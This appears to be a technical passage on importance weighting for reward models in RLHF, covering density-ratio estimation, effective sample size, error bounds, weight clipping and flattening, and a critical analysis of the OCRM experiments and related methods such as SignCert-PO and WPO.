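The easiest check is whether the weights average about 1 over held-out labelled inputs. In the example, the doubled edge weight raises the average to 1.6. With correct weights and 1,000 labelled states, the average has a standard error of about 0.08, so 1.6 would be a clear warning. The check is only useful before the weights are rescaled, because rescaling makes the average 1 without repairing the proportions. Engineers can also compare weighted averages of other features, such as response length or distance from the goal, with the target averages.

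Passing these checks is weak evidence that the estimated ratios are accurate. Enabe and Provasi tested their network on one-dimensional normal distributions, where they knew the true ratio, with 10,000 samples from each. For a mean shift of 0.5, the unconstrained fit matched every average they checked, but its root-mean-square error was 0.127, more than twice the limit of 0.05 they had set in advance. The error had been about 0.065 near step 200 of 2,000 and rose afterwards as the network overfitted its sample. Constraining the average ratio to 1 lowered the final error to 0.094, and matching two feature averages as well lowered it to 0.080, still above the limit.

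Larger shifts produced a different failure. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same variance as the weighted set, and low values usually indicate a problem. For a mean shift of 2, the correct weights had an effective sample size of 1.8% of the data, but the fitted weights had 4.3%. The network had underestimated the largest ratios, which made its weights appear more reliable than the correct ones.

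When the weights come from a classifier, its calibration matters more than its accuracy. Among held-out inputs that the classifier scores at about 0.9, about 90% should come from the target. In the robot example, 1,000 held-out states from each group would include 50 labelled and 600 visited edge states. A classifier that outputs 0.96 for these edge states predicts that 624 of the 650 are visited, which is nearly five standard errors too many. With a tenth as many held-out states, it would predict about 62 of 65 when the true number is 60, a gap that chance could explain. Calibration is therefore hardest to verify for the largest weights, where there are few labelled examples.

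Engineers can also refit the estimator on different random halves of the data, or from different starting parameters, and compare the weights of individual examples. If one refit gives an edge state a weight of 12 and another gives it 24, the estimate is too unstable to use without limiting the weights. Agreement between refits doesn't show that the weights are right, because an estimator that gives every input a weight of 1 will produce the same weights on every refit and pass the average check without correcting anything.

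These checks use only the inputs, so they can't detect a change in judgements. Enabe and Provasi used weighted labelled data from bank-marketing and census records to compute an upper limit on target error, meant to hold 95% of the time. It held in all ten runs on each of three datasets where the share of positive labels stayed nearly constant. It failed in all ten on the bank data, where that share rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. That rise doesn't prove that covariate shift was the wrong assumption, because the share can rise without any change in the correct labels if inputs that tend to be positive become more common. Capping the weights at 5 may also have contributed to the failure.

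Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, avoid the assumption by weighting inputs and labels together. They say this requires some information about labels in the target, because unlabelled data generally isn't enough to identify the type of shift. Two small groups of examples with known but different shares of positives can be enough.

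### Images and long text

Direct estimators that use kernels depend on distances between inputs, which become less informative as the number of features grows. Enabe and Provasi ran KLIEP and uLSIF on tables with 46 and 147 features. At the standard settings, both gave nearly equal weights, with an effective sample size of about 97% of the data. A classifier's weights were far more uneven, with an effective sample size of 9% to 28%. Tuning the kernels' width might have helped, but they did not test this, and without the true ratios the accuracy of the classifier's weights is unknown. An 84-by-84 colour image has over 21,000 numbers, so estimating ratios with kernels would be much harder.

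Classifiers work better on images but tend to err in the opposite direction. If the labelled images come from one camera and the policy's images from another, a good classifier separates them by colour or noise alone. Nearly all labelled images then receive weights close to zero, even when they show the same situations that the policy encounters.

One response is to estimate the ratio on features that a network extracts from the image. The weight then becomes the average of the true weights over all inputs with the same features. This helps if the features omit the camera's colour cast, but it does harm if they omit something that matters. If the features could not distinguish near states from edge states, both would get a weight of 0.90/0.30, or 3, instead of their true weights of 1.2 and 12. Kimura and Hino describe an alternative that uses an invertible generative model to map both distributions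 into a shared space where they lie closer together. Because the mapping loses no information, it preserves the ratio between the original inputs, but it also keeps the irrelevant differences.

With text, the difficulty remains even when the ratio is exact. If the current policy makes each token of a 500-token response just 1% more likely, the response becomes 145 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 21,000. Many such changes in token probability are unrelated to quality. A policy that has learned to open every response with a greeting gives almost no probability to old responses without one, so the judgements on those responses get almost no weight under a correct ratio, although most of them still hold.

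### Keeping up with a changing policy

Weights computed for one version of the policy are slightly wrong after the next update. Recomputing them and retraining the reward model after every update would be ideal, but Ackermann and colleagues consider that computationally infeasible for language models. They instead retrain once every 100,000 training samples, which is two or three times in a run. This interval gave better results than 25,000 or 50,000 samples. They suspect this is because each switch to a retrained reward model also resets the policy's estimate of expected reward, which takes time to become accurate again. More frequent correction is therefore not necessarily better, even if the weights are exact.

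When the ratio is exact, recomputing the weights takes little compute. The old probabilities never change, so engineers can store them and run the current policy once over each labelled response. When the ratio is estimated, each update needs a fresh sample of visited states and a new classifier. If engineers add the new states to the old sample, the classifier estimates the ratio for a mix of old and current policies. For example, if the policy spent 20% of its time at the edge when half of the sample was collected and 60% when the other half was, the edge weight comes out as 8 instead of 12. Replacing the old states avoids this error. To decide when to update, engineers can test whether a classifier can distinguish the states behind the current weights from the policy's latest states, and recompute the weights once its accuracy rises well above one half.

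## The weighted reward loss and its variance

Training minimizes the weighted average of the Bradley-Terry losses on the labelled comparisons. If the weights are correct, this average estimates the reward model's loss on comparisons between the current policy's responses. But a few comparisons may dominate the average, so that a thousand labels are only as informative as a hundred equally weighted ones.

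### Deriving the weighted loss

Suppose the current policy writes two responses to a prompt s independently, and a judge prefers a to b. The probability of this outcome is

P(s) × π_new(a) × π_new(b) × P(judge prefers a to b),

where π_new(a) is the probability that the current policy gives response a to that prompt. The labelled comparisons follow the same expression with the old policy, π_old, in place of π_new. Dividing one by the other gives the weight that Ackermann and colleagues use:

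w = [π_new(a) / π_old(a)] × [π_new(b) / π_old(b)].

The judge's probability cancels because the same judges would face the same two responses, whichever policy wrote them. The cancellation does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, or any other model. Over N labelled comparisons, the weighted loss is

−(1/N) × sum of w × log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)).

The weight also multiplies the slope of the loss. A comparison that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 1 has a slope of 0.27. A weight of 4.5 raises it to 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1 for an unweighted comparison.

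The formula for the weight depends on how the comparisons were collected. If the target has a different mix of prompts, P(s) no longer cancels, and the weight must include a third ratio for the prompt. If two different models wrote the responses, the denominator for each response is its probability under the model that wrote it.

Weighted Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that trains the policy directly on preferences, omits the denominator of the importance weight and weights each response by its probability under the current policy alone. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the old policy gave all responses the same probability. Suppose the current policy gives one response a probability of 0.02 and another 0.01, while the old policy gave them 0.04 and 0.005. The correct ratios are 0.5 and 2, but the numerators alone give the first response twice the weight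 of the second.

### When weighting changes the answer

Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who introduced the covariate-shift assumption in 2000, showed that weighting matters when the model class does not contain the truth. The argument of Ackermann and colleagues relies on this misspecification. If the class does contain the truth, the unweighted fit usually has less variance than the weighted one.

Let x be the amount of detail in a response, with x = 0 for too little, 1 for the right amount and 2 for too much. The true rewards for these are 0, 1 and 0. A linear reward model can only treat more detail as always better or always worse. Suppose 45% of the labelled responses have x = 0, 45% have x = 1 and 10% have x = 2. The least-squares line through the true rewards has a slope of +0.37. The policy then learns to write more detail, and the shares become 10%, 45% and 45%. The best line now has a slope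 of −0.37. Fitting the old responses with weights of 0.22, 1 and 4.5 gives this second line.

The preference loss gives nearly the same result. If judges choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the best slopes are +0.35 and −0.35. Among pairs of the new policy's responses that differ in quality, the model with the positive slope ranks 18% correctly, and the model with the negative slope ranks 82% correctly.

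In this example, weighting removes much more error than it adds. With 100 labelled scores that have noise of standard deviation 1, it removes an error of 0.74 and raises the standard error of the slope from about 0.18 to 0.24. If the true reward were a straight line, the same weights would remove no error and multiply the variance of the slope by 2.2.

A quadratic model, 2x − x², fits the true reward under both sets of shares. The weights make no difference here because x takes only three values, and a quadratic can match the average label at each one regardless of its weight. Weights matter only when fitting one group of examples better means fitting another worse.

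The weighted line is also accurate only near the current policy. It assigns higher reward to less detail, so a policy that follows it for long enough ends up at x = 0, where the true reward is again 0. This is one reason to recompute the weights as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues also caution that correcting the reward model does not guarantee that training will reach the best policy.

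### Preferences that no reward function fits

The quadratic removed the problem, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a larger network sometimes cannot. If no set of scores reproduces the judges' preference probabilities, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward depends on the policy that wrote the responses, even with unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score.

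One of their examples has three judges and three responses. The first judge ranks the responses C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each judge is consistent, but for a judge picked at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and no scores can reproduce this cycle.

Munos and colleagues show that under the best Bradley-Terry reward, each response's average win rate against the sampling policy equals its average win rate under the judges' preferences. If the policy produces the three responses equally often, each wins half the time and they get equal scores. If it produces C 80% of the time and the others 10% each, B wins 62% of its comparisons, C 50% and A 38%, and the best scores are about 0.48, 0 and −0.48. If it produces A 80% of the time instead, C scores highest and B lowest.

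Importance weighting still recovers the scores that suit the current policy here, but no scores can fully summarize these preferences. Munos and colleagues propose training a preference model instead, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its output for a given pair doesn't depend on which policy wrote the pair, but with limited data, its accuracy still depends on which pairs the judges saw.

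### Effective sample size

The usual measure of what weighting costs is

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

If all weights are equal, this is the number of examples. If one example carries all the weight, it is 1.

The three groups of robot states from the previous section had 700 states with weight 0.14, 250 with weight 1.2 and 50 with weight 12. The weights sum to about 1,000 and their squares to about 7,574, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 7,574, or about 132. The 1,000 labels estimate the loss under the new policy about as precisely as 132 labels collected from that policy would. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.044, compared with 0.016 for 1,000 equally weighted labels.

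The formula uses only the weights and is accurate when losses vary about equally in every group. Edge states are the hardest to judge, so their losses probably vary more than those in other groups. The real precision would then be lower than we would expect from 132 labels.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size more for comparisons than for single labels because each comparison's weight is a product of two ratios. Suppose the 1,000 labels were comparisons between two states drawn independently from the same three groups. Only 2 or 3 comparisons would involve two edge states. Each would have a weight of 12 × 12, or 144, and together they would account for about 36% of the total weight. The mean squared weight is the square of its value for single states, so the effective sample size falls to about 17, which is under 2% of the comparisons, compared with 13% for single labels.

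### Error bounds

The bound of Ackermann and colleagues concerns the excess loss, which is the trained reward model's loss on the current policy's comparisons minus the lowest loss that any parameters could achieve. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 4W × complexity + W × L × √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

W is the largest possible weight and L is the largest possible loss. The Rademacher complexity term measures how well the reward models in the class can fit random labels on N comparisons. For networks whose parameters have bounded size, it shrinks as N grows. If W is finite, the excess loss therefore approaches zero as N grows.

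The bound is very loose for realistic numbers of labels. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, L is about 2.13. With 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.18 without weights. With W = 12 it is 2.2, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is vacuous. Getting the term back down to 0.18 would take 144 times as many comparisons.

W describes the single worst case, which may be very rare. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri published bounds in 2010 that depend mainly on the average squared weight. For one reward model fixed in advance, and a loss between 0 and 1, the true target loss exceeds the weighted estimate by at most

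2W ln(1/δ) / (3N) + √(2 × (average of w²) × ln(1/δ) / N).

The largest weight now appears in a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the robot example the average squared weight is 7.57, and the two terms are 0.02 and 0.21. Unweighted labels from the target would give about 0.08 in total. If the weights have no maximum but their average square is finite, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri still obtain a guarantee, but with a slower rate. The average square can be infinite, for instance when both distributions are normal with the same mean and the target's variance is at least twice the source's. A policy that explores much more widely than the labelled data might come close to this case.

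*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) bounds a neural network's error rate on the target by two terms. The first is the weighted share of training examples whose margin is below a chosen threshold. The second is proportional to the square root of the average squared weight, divided by that threshold and by √N. When the weights average 1, the average squared weight is N divided by the effective sample size, so for a given threshold the second term depends only on the effective sample size. In the robot example, the second term is 2.75 times as large as without a shift.

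All of these bounds take the density ratios as known. Errors in estimated ratios come on top.

### Limiting large weights

Engineers can give up some of the correction in return for a larger effective sample size. Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. A third option uses the relative density ratio as the weight. The table shows all three applied to the 1,000 robot states.

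| Weights | Far | Near | Edge | Edge share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Full | 0.14 | 1.2 | 12 | 60% | 132 |
| Flattened, exponent 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 3.46 | 24% | 506 |
| Relative, target share ½ | 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.85 | 17% | 570 |
| Clipped at 4 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 4 | 33% | 307 |

The policy spends 60% of its time at the edge, so every method except full weighting gives those states too little weight when training the reward model. For a fairer comparison, one can tune each method to give the edge the same 24% of the weight. The effective sample size is then 396 for clipping with a cap of about 2.6, 434 for relative weights with a target share of 0.315, and 506 for flattening. Flattening has the largest effective sample size because it leaves more weight on the far states, where the policy spends only 10% of its time.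 Those states get 37% of the total weight under flattening, 25% under relative weights and 19% under clipping. Clipping keeps the proportions correct for all examples below the cap, so it suits cases where a few extreme weights are the only problem.

Kimura and Hino add that flattening, unlike relative weighting, still requires the ordinary density ratio, which makes it less stable numerically.

Self-normalization divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by N. It doesn't change the relative weights, so the table's second row applies to it too. The estimated loss now stays within the range of the individual losses, and an unusually high or low number of edge states in the sample distorts it less. Dividing by the total over the whole dataset leaves the best parameters unchanged, but dividing by the total within each small training batch changes them. About 44% of batches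 of 16 contain no edge state. Normalization enlarges the weights of the other states in those batches, and the edge states' average share of the weight falls from 60% to about 40%.

For language models, flattening the weights to (π_new/π_old)^η trains the reward model for a policy proportional to π_old^(1−η) × π_new^η, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the current policy is optimal for a KL coefficient β, then by the exponential formula given earlier, the flattened target is the policy that a coefficient of β/η would have produced, so an exponent of 0.5 corresponds to doubling the KL coefficient.

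In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flattened their relative weights with the exponent η = 0.001. This lowers the upper limit from 10 to 1.0023, so no comparison's loss can be weighted up by more than 0.23%. A comparison loses half its weight only if the current policy makes the pair e^693 times less likely than the old policy did. For two responses of 106 tokens each, that is a drop by a factor of about 26 at every token. The weights therefore stay close to 1 unless the policy has moved very far, so the flattening removes most of the correction along with most of the variance.

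They recommend choosing the exponent so that the weight is roughly the geometric mean of the token-by-token ratios. For a response of 106 tokens, that exponent would be 1/106, or about 0.009, considerably larger than the one they used. They also consider it redundant to use both flattening and relative weights.

An engineer can choose an exponent or a cap by importance-weighted cross-validation. The engineer trains a reward model for each candidate setting, measures its loss on held-out labels, and multiplies each held-out loss by its full density ratio. Kimura and Hino show that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the target loss. But the estimate has the same problem of large weights as the training loss, and with 100 held-out states from the robot example it would depend mostly on about five edge states. Kimura and Hino also cite 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted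 estimates were consistently below the true error. A small set of fresh labels from the target avoids this problem.

### Why weights fade in deep networks

A large network can often fit every training label, much as the quadratic model fits all three points. It then has little need to accept errors on low-weight examples to reduce errors on high-weight ones. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of identically weighted models with different random initializations.

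A success detector with one input shows why. Suppose its score is ax + b, and it is trained on a success at x = 1 with a weight of 16 and a failure at x = −1 with a weight of 1. Under the exponential loss, which the logistic loss resembles for large margins, the success contributes 16e^(−(a+b)) and the failure contributes e^(−(a−b)). For a given a, the total is smallest at b = ½ ln 16, or about 1.39, which puts the boundary between the classes at x = −1.39/a. Once the detector separates the examples, training keeps lowering the loss by increasing a. The boundary is at −0.35 when a = 4 and at −0.035 when a = 40. As a grows, it approaches x = 0, halfway between the examples, where it would be without any weights.

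Xu and colleagues prove this for linear models on separable data. Gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, and the weights affect only how fast. After t steps, the distance from that boundary is proportional to 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. They obtain a similar result for the margin of neural networks without bias terms as the penalty on parameter size approaches zero.

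The slow rate explains why weighting can still appear to work. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases using extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for only 3 or 4. Importance weights may therefore affect a reward model trained only briefly, but the size of the effect depends on when training stops.

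An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, also preserves some of the weights' effect. In the example it stops a from growing, so the boundary stays off-centre. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights count, and that the theory of importance weighting gives no rule for setting it. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not preserve the effect, presumably because it does not limit parameter size.

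Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the image experiment on a smaller scale, and the effect disappeared after about 230 passes. Vo also tested covariate shift, which is closer to a reward model's situation. The task was to tell animals from vehicles when the ratios of cats to dogs and cars to trucks differed between training and testing. Validation accuracy was about 50% for the weighted model, the unweighted model and a model trained without any shift. None of the models had learned the task, so the test gives no evidence for or against weighting.

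Another way to keep the effect is to change the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the effect fades because the usual losses have an exponential tail, and that it does not fade for losses with a polynomial tail. If the loss in the example is 1/margin, the best b solves 16/(a + b)² = 1/(a − b)², which gives b = 0.6a. The boundary is then at x = −0.6 for every a, so the weight's effect lasts however long training continues.

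With a polynomial loss, a reward model's large score differences no longer correspond to probabilities of preference, as they do with the logistic loss. Policy training depends on the size of score differences as well as their order, so engineers would have to recalibrate the scores or the KL coefficient.

Resampling is a simpler alternative, in which engineers keep each labelled example with a probability proportional to its weight. In the robot example, this keeps all 50 edge states, about 25 near ones and about 8 far ones. The remaining 83 examples match the target proportions, but they number fewer than the effective sample size of 132. Byrd and Lipton found that removing training images of one class had a lasting effect on a network's predictions, and that weighting the loss did not undo it. They suggest that subsampling might replace weighting when the training set is large.

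### Noisy preference labels

The noise in preference labels can keep the weights relevant. Xu and colleagues show that when a linear model cannot separate the data, the weights determine the solution that training reaches on the non-separable part. If three of four judges prefer a to b, no reward model can agree with all four. The loss on that pair is smallest when the score difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, so training does not increase the difference without limit. Fitting the reward model then requires a compromise between pairs, which the weights influence.

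Many datasets contain only one label per pair, however, and a large network can memorize a wrong label as easily as a right one. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, and the weights still had little effect after long training. Preference data is noisier, since a single judge may be right about 84% of the time, based on the agreement rates reported earlier. Noise at this level should take longer to memorize, but a network can still memorize it when every pair appears once.

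Ackermann and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question for human labels. They always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, instead of sampling the winner with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Their labels therefore have no random disagreement, and a large enough reward model could in principle separate them all. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, so applying their result to density ratios on comparisons is an extrapolation.

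Engineers can check whether the importance weights are losing their influence by tracking accuracy on the training comparisons. If judges are right about 84% of the time, a reward model that had learned the true preferences and memorized nothing would agree with about 84% of the labels. Training accuracy well above that suggests memorization, and as it approaches 100% the weights are likely to be losing their influence. A more direct check is to train a second reward model without importance weights for the same number of steps and compare how the two rank pairs of the current policy's responses. If they rank nearly all pairs the same way, the weights have had little effect, either because their influence faded or because the unweighted model already fitted both distributions.

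## Experiments with reweighted reward models

Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) directly test whether importance weighting improves a learned reward while a language model trains against it. In nearly all published comparisons, OCRM produced better policies than ordinary reinforcement learning. It is much less clear how much of the gain comes from the weights, because the method changes several things at once and its weights are close to 1.

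### How OCRM works

The procedure needs one set of labelled comparisons and no new labels afterwards.

1. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy, label them, and train a first reward model without weights.
2. Train the policy on that reward model for k samples (100,000 in the main experiments).
3. Run the current policy over every labelled response, and compute each pair's weight from the current and starting probabilities.
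4. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with these weights.
5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
6. Reset the optimizer and the value function, the network that predicts the expected reward.
7. Return to step 2.

Ackermann and colleagues count each stretch of policy training as a round. The first round uses an unweighted reward model, so a two-round run uses one reweighted model and a three-round run uses two.

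Step 5 makes sense because the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and after reweighting, that region should be around the current policy instead of the starting one. Step 6 is necessary because the old value function predicts scores from a reward model no longer in use.

In a small experiment, the procedure worked as the theory predicts. The policy picks a point in a square, and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The reward model has a single hidden layer of four units, far too few to represent that surface. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model lost accuracy around the new policy. When the reward model was retrained with importance weights every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. The weights were not flattened, which is practical when an action is two numbers rather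 than a hundred tokens.

Training a 1-billion-parameter language model on eight GPUs took 549 minutes with the ordinary method and 653 minutes, or 19% more, with three-round OCRM. Each correction took about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 to retrain the reward model, while each round of policy training took 169.

### Results on summaries and chat

The language-model experiments cover two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs of responses from the starting policy. The table gives the percentage of each trained policy's responses that this model later scored above the reference response in the dataset. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline. DPO and WPO train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

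| Task and policy | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
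| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Only the first row averages three random seeds, each with its own starting policy and labelled pairs. The standard deviations in that row are 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two rounds of OCRM and 1.7 for three. The two-round gain of 8.5 points is about 3.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Two-round OCRM also used fewer policy samples than PPO, 200,000 against 300,000.

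Every row except the first comes from a single seed. On the chatbot task, the three-round gains over PPO are 3.2 and 3.4 points, little more than the spread between seeds in the first row. The largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a weak baseline. PPO did worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia model, and 17.5 points worse than DPO. The 6.9-billion-parameter row uses GRPO instead of PPO as the baseline, and a reward model built from the 1-billion-parameter policy to save memory.

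Ackermann and colleagues ran a few further checks, each on one seed. On the summarization task, five rounds gave 74.9%, barely more than the 74.4% from four, so the gains level off. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two-round OCRM 62.9% and three-round OCRM 70.4%. OCRM still beat PPO with smaller labelled sets, although DPO and WPO did better when labels were scarce. On the chatbot task, the number of distinct meanings among 20 responses to the same prompt fell slightly, from 11.9 to 11.3.

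Win rates in these experiments measure agreement with the gold model, which does not always score human writing highest. For one post about a dog that had eaten chocolate, the gold model scored the human reference summary −12.7, PPO's summary −9.43 and OCRM's −7.06.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

To separate the effects of the method's steps, Ackermann and colleagues ran versions of PPO that include some of them. All runs in the table below use the same policy size and task, with one seed.

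| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with moved KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model improves the result by 7.9 points, which is 88% of OCRM's two-round gain and 65% of its three-round gain. The ablation table doesn't give the number of rounds for the moved-reference run, so OCRM's remaining advantage is either 1.1 points, which is well within the variation between seeds, or 4.2 points, which is only modestly outside it.

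Moving the reference helps partly because it loosens the penalty. Suppose each round trains to its optimum. By the exponential formula given earlier, the policy after two rounds is

π_3 ∝ π_1 × e^((R_1 + R_2)/β),

where π_1 is the starting policy, and R_1 and R_2 are the reward models of the two rounds. If R_1 and R_2 are the same model, this equals a single run with β halved. After three rounds, β would effectively be a third of its nominal value, or about 0.017 instead of 0.05.

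A weaker penalty doesn't seem to explain all of OCRM's advantage over ordinary PPO. Ackermann and colleagues varied the penalty weight β in PPO and found that 0.03 beat the 0.05 used in their main experiments, but no setting matched OCRM. They did not tune β for OCRM, so the comparison does not obviously favour their own method.

The formula suggests a second way OCRM could help without correcting for shift. If R_1 and R_2 differ, the policy optimizes their sum, which is equivalent to averaging them. Errors that differ between the models partly cancel, and a response that exploits a quirk of the first model gets less credit once the second replaces it. Two models trained on the same comparisons probably share most of their errors, so this benefit might be small. But it would arise even if the second model were trained without importance weights.

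None of the ablations retrains the reward model each round on the unweighted comparisons while still moving the reference and resetting the value function. The moved-reference run and the reset run both keep the first reward model throughout, so comparing them with OCRM mixes the effect of weighting with the effect of retraining.

The missing control matters because the flattening exponent of 0.001 keeps the weights nearly equal. A pair whose log density ratio is −100 gets a weight of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, and a pair at −500 gets about 0.61. These figures are calculated from the exponent, and the relative weighting hardly changes them. Even if the log ratios were spread evenly between 0 and −500, the effective sample size would be 98% of the number of pairs. The reward model is therefore retrained on nearly the same data as before.

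A sweep over the exponent gives some indirect evidence. The first row also uses relative weighting, which changes its result by at most 0.1 points. All runs have two rounds and one seed. The values in the weight columns are again calculated.

| Exponent | Weight at log ratio −100 | Weight at log ratio −500 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, relative | 0.90 | 0.61 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 74.3% |
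| 0.003 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0000003 | 72.2% |

All five runs beat PPO's 64.4% win rate in the same sweep. But the win rate shows no trend as the weights go from nearly uniform to very uneven, and it varies about as much across the runs as between seeds. If correcting for shift produced most of the gain, the exponent should matter more. The missing control is an exponent of 0, which would have given every pair a weight of 1.

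Most of the benefit may come from the moved reference and the fresh reward model. It is also possible that a mild correction suffices and a stronger one adds little, perhaps because a large network fits the gold model's noiseless labels whatever the weights, as the previous section described. More seeds would help decide between these explanations. With a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, four seeds per method would give the difference between two methods a standard error of about 2 points. Four seeds might therefore reveal an effect of 4 points, but not one of 1 point.

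The sweep is also relevant to the advice to use the geometric mean of the token-by-token ratios. Ackermann and colleagues describe their exponent of 0.001 as approximately that mean, but that would be correct for responses of 1,000 tokens, and responses in the chatbot task have 106. The advice may still be reasonable, because 0.01, the tested value closest to the geometric mean, did as well as 0.001.

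### A follow-up that reweights the policy update

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the reward model unchanged and reduce the influence of scores that look unreliable. Three of the five authors also wrote the OCRM paper, so this paper's results are not an independent replication.

Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on Dr.GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each. The sign of what remains, called the advantage, decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. A small error in the reward model can flip that sign for some responses more easily than for others. If the reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features, the smallest change in those feature weights that flips the sign is

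radius = |advantage| / (distance of the response's features from the group's average features).

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of error to guard against. For example, if ε is 0.1 and two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, a response at a distance of 2 from the group's average has a radius of 0.5/2 = 0.25 and a multiplier of 0.6. A response at a distance of 10 has a radius of 0.5/10 = 0.05 and a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its high score. The calculation doesn't require the labelled comparisons or the starting policy's probabilities.

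In one comparison by Ono and colleagues, Dr.GRPO alone had a win rate of 21.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Adding OCRM raised it to 57.6%, on a single seed. SignCert-PO, which never retrains the reward model, reached 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and SignCert-PO with OCRM reached 62.3%. OCRM therefore greatly improved a baseline that performed badly, but SignCert-PO did at least as well without it. The 2.3 points OCRM added to SignCert-PO are about one standard deviation of SignCert-PO's win rate.

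### Weighting inside direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the reward model and the policy. It starts from the same exponential formula. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β times the log of the policy's probability over the reference policy's probability, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this expression in place of R in the Bradley-Terry loss:

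loss = −log σ(β × [log π(winner)/π_ref(winner) − log π(loser)/π_ref(loser)]).

Training needs no sampling and no separate reward model. But the comparisons are fixed while the policy moves away from the responses in them, so the argument for importance weighting also applies here.

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, weight each labelled pair by the product of the current policy's probabilities for its two responses. To justify this, they imagine drawing a prompt, sampling two responses from the current policy, and keeping the pair only if the dataset already contains a label for it. Over many draws, each labelled pair would appear in proportion to its weight.

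The argument counts every pair in the dataset once, which hides the problem with the missing denominator. If the models that wrote the responses favoured one style, the dataset contains many similar pairs in that style, and together they get too much weight. When those models are unknown, though, the denominator is unavailable, and Ackermann and colleagues accept the weight without it as a reasonable choice.

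The raw probability of a long response is far too small to use as a weight. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 10^−30. Zhou and colleagues instead take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.5 here. Even then, responses from the current policy itself get unequal weights, because its token probabilities tend to be higher on some prompts than on others. To correct this, they divide each token's probability by the expected probability of a randomly sampled token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that sum is 0.38, so the first token contributes a factor of 1.32 and the third contributes 0.53.

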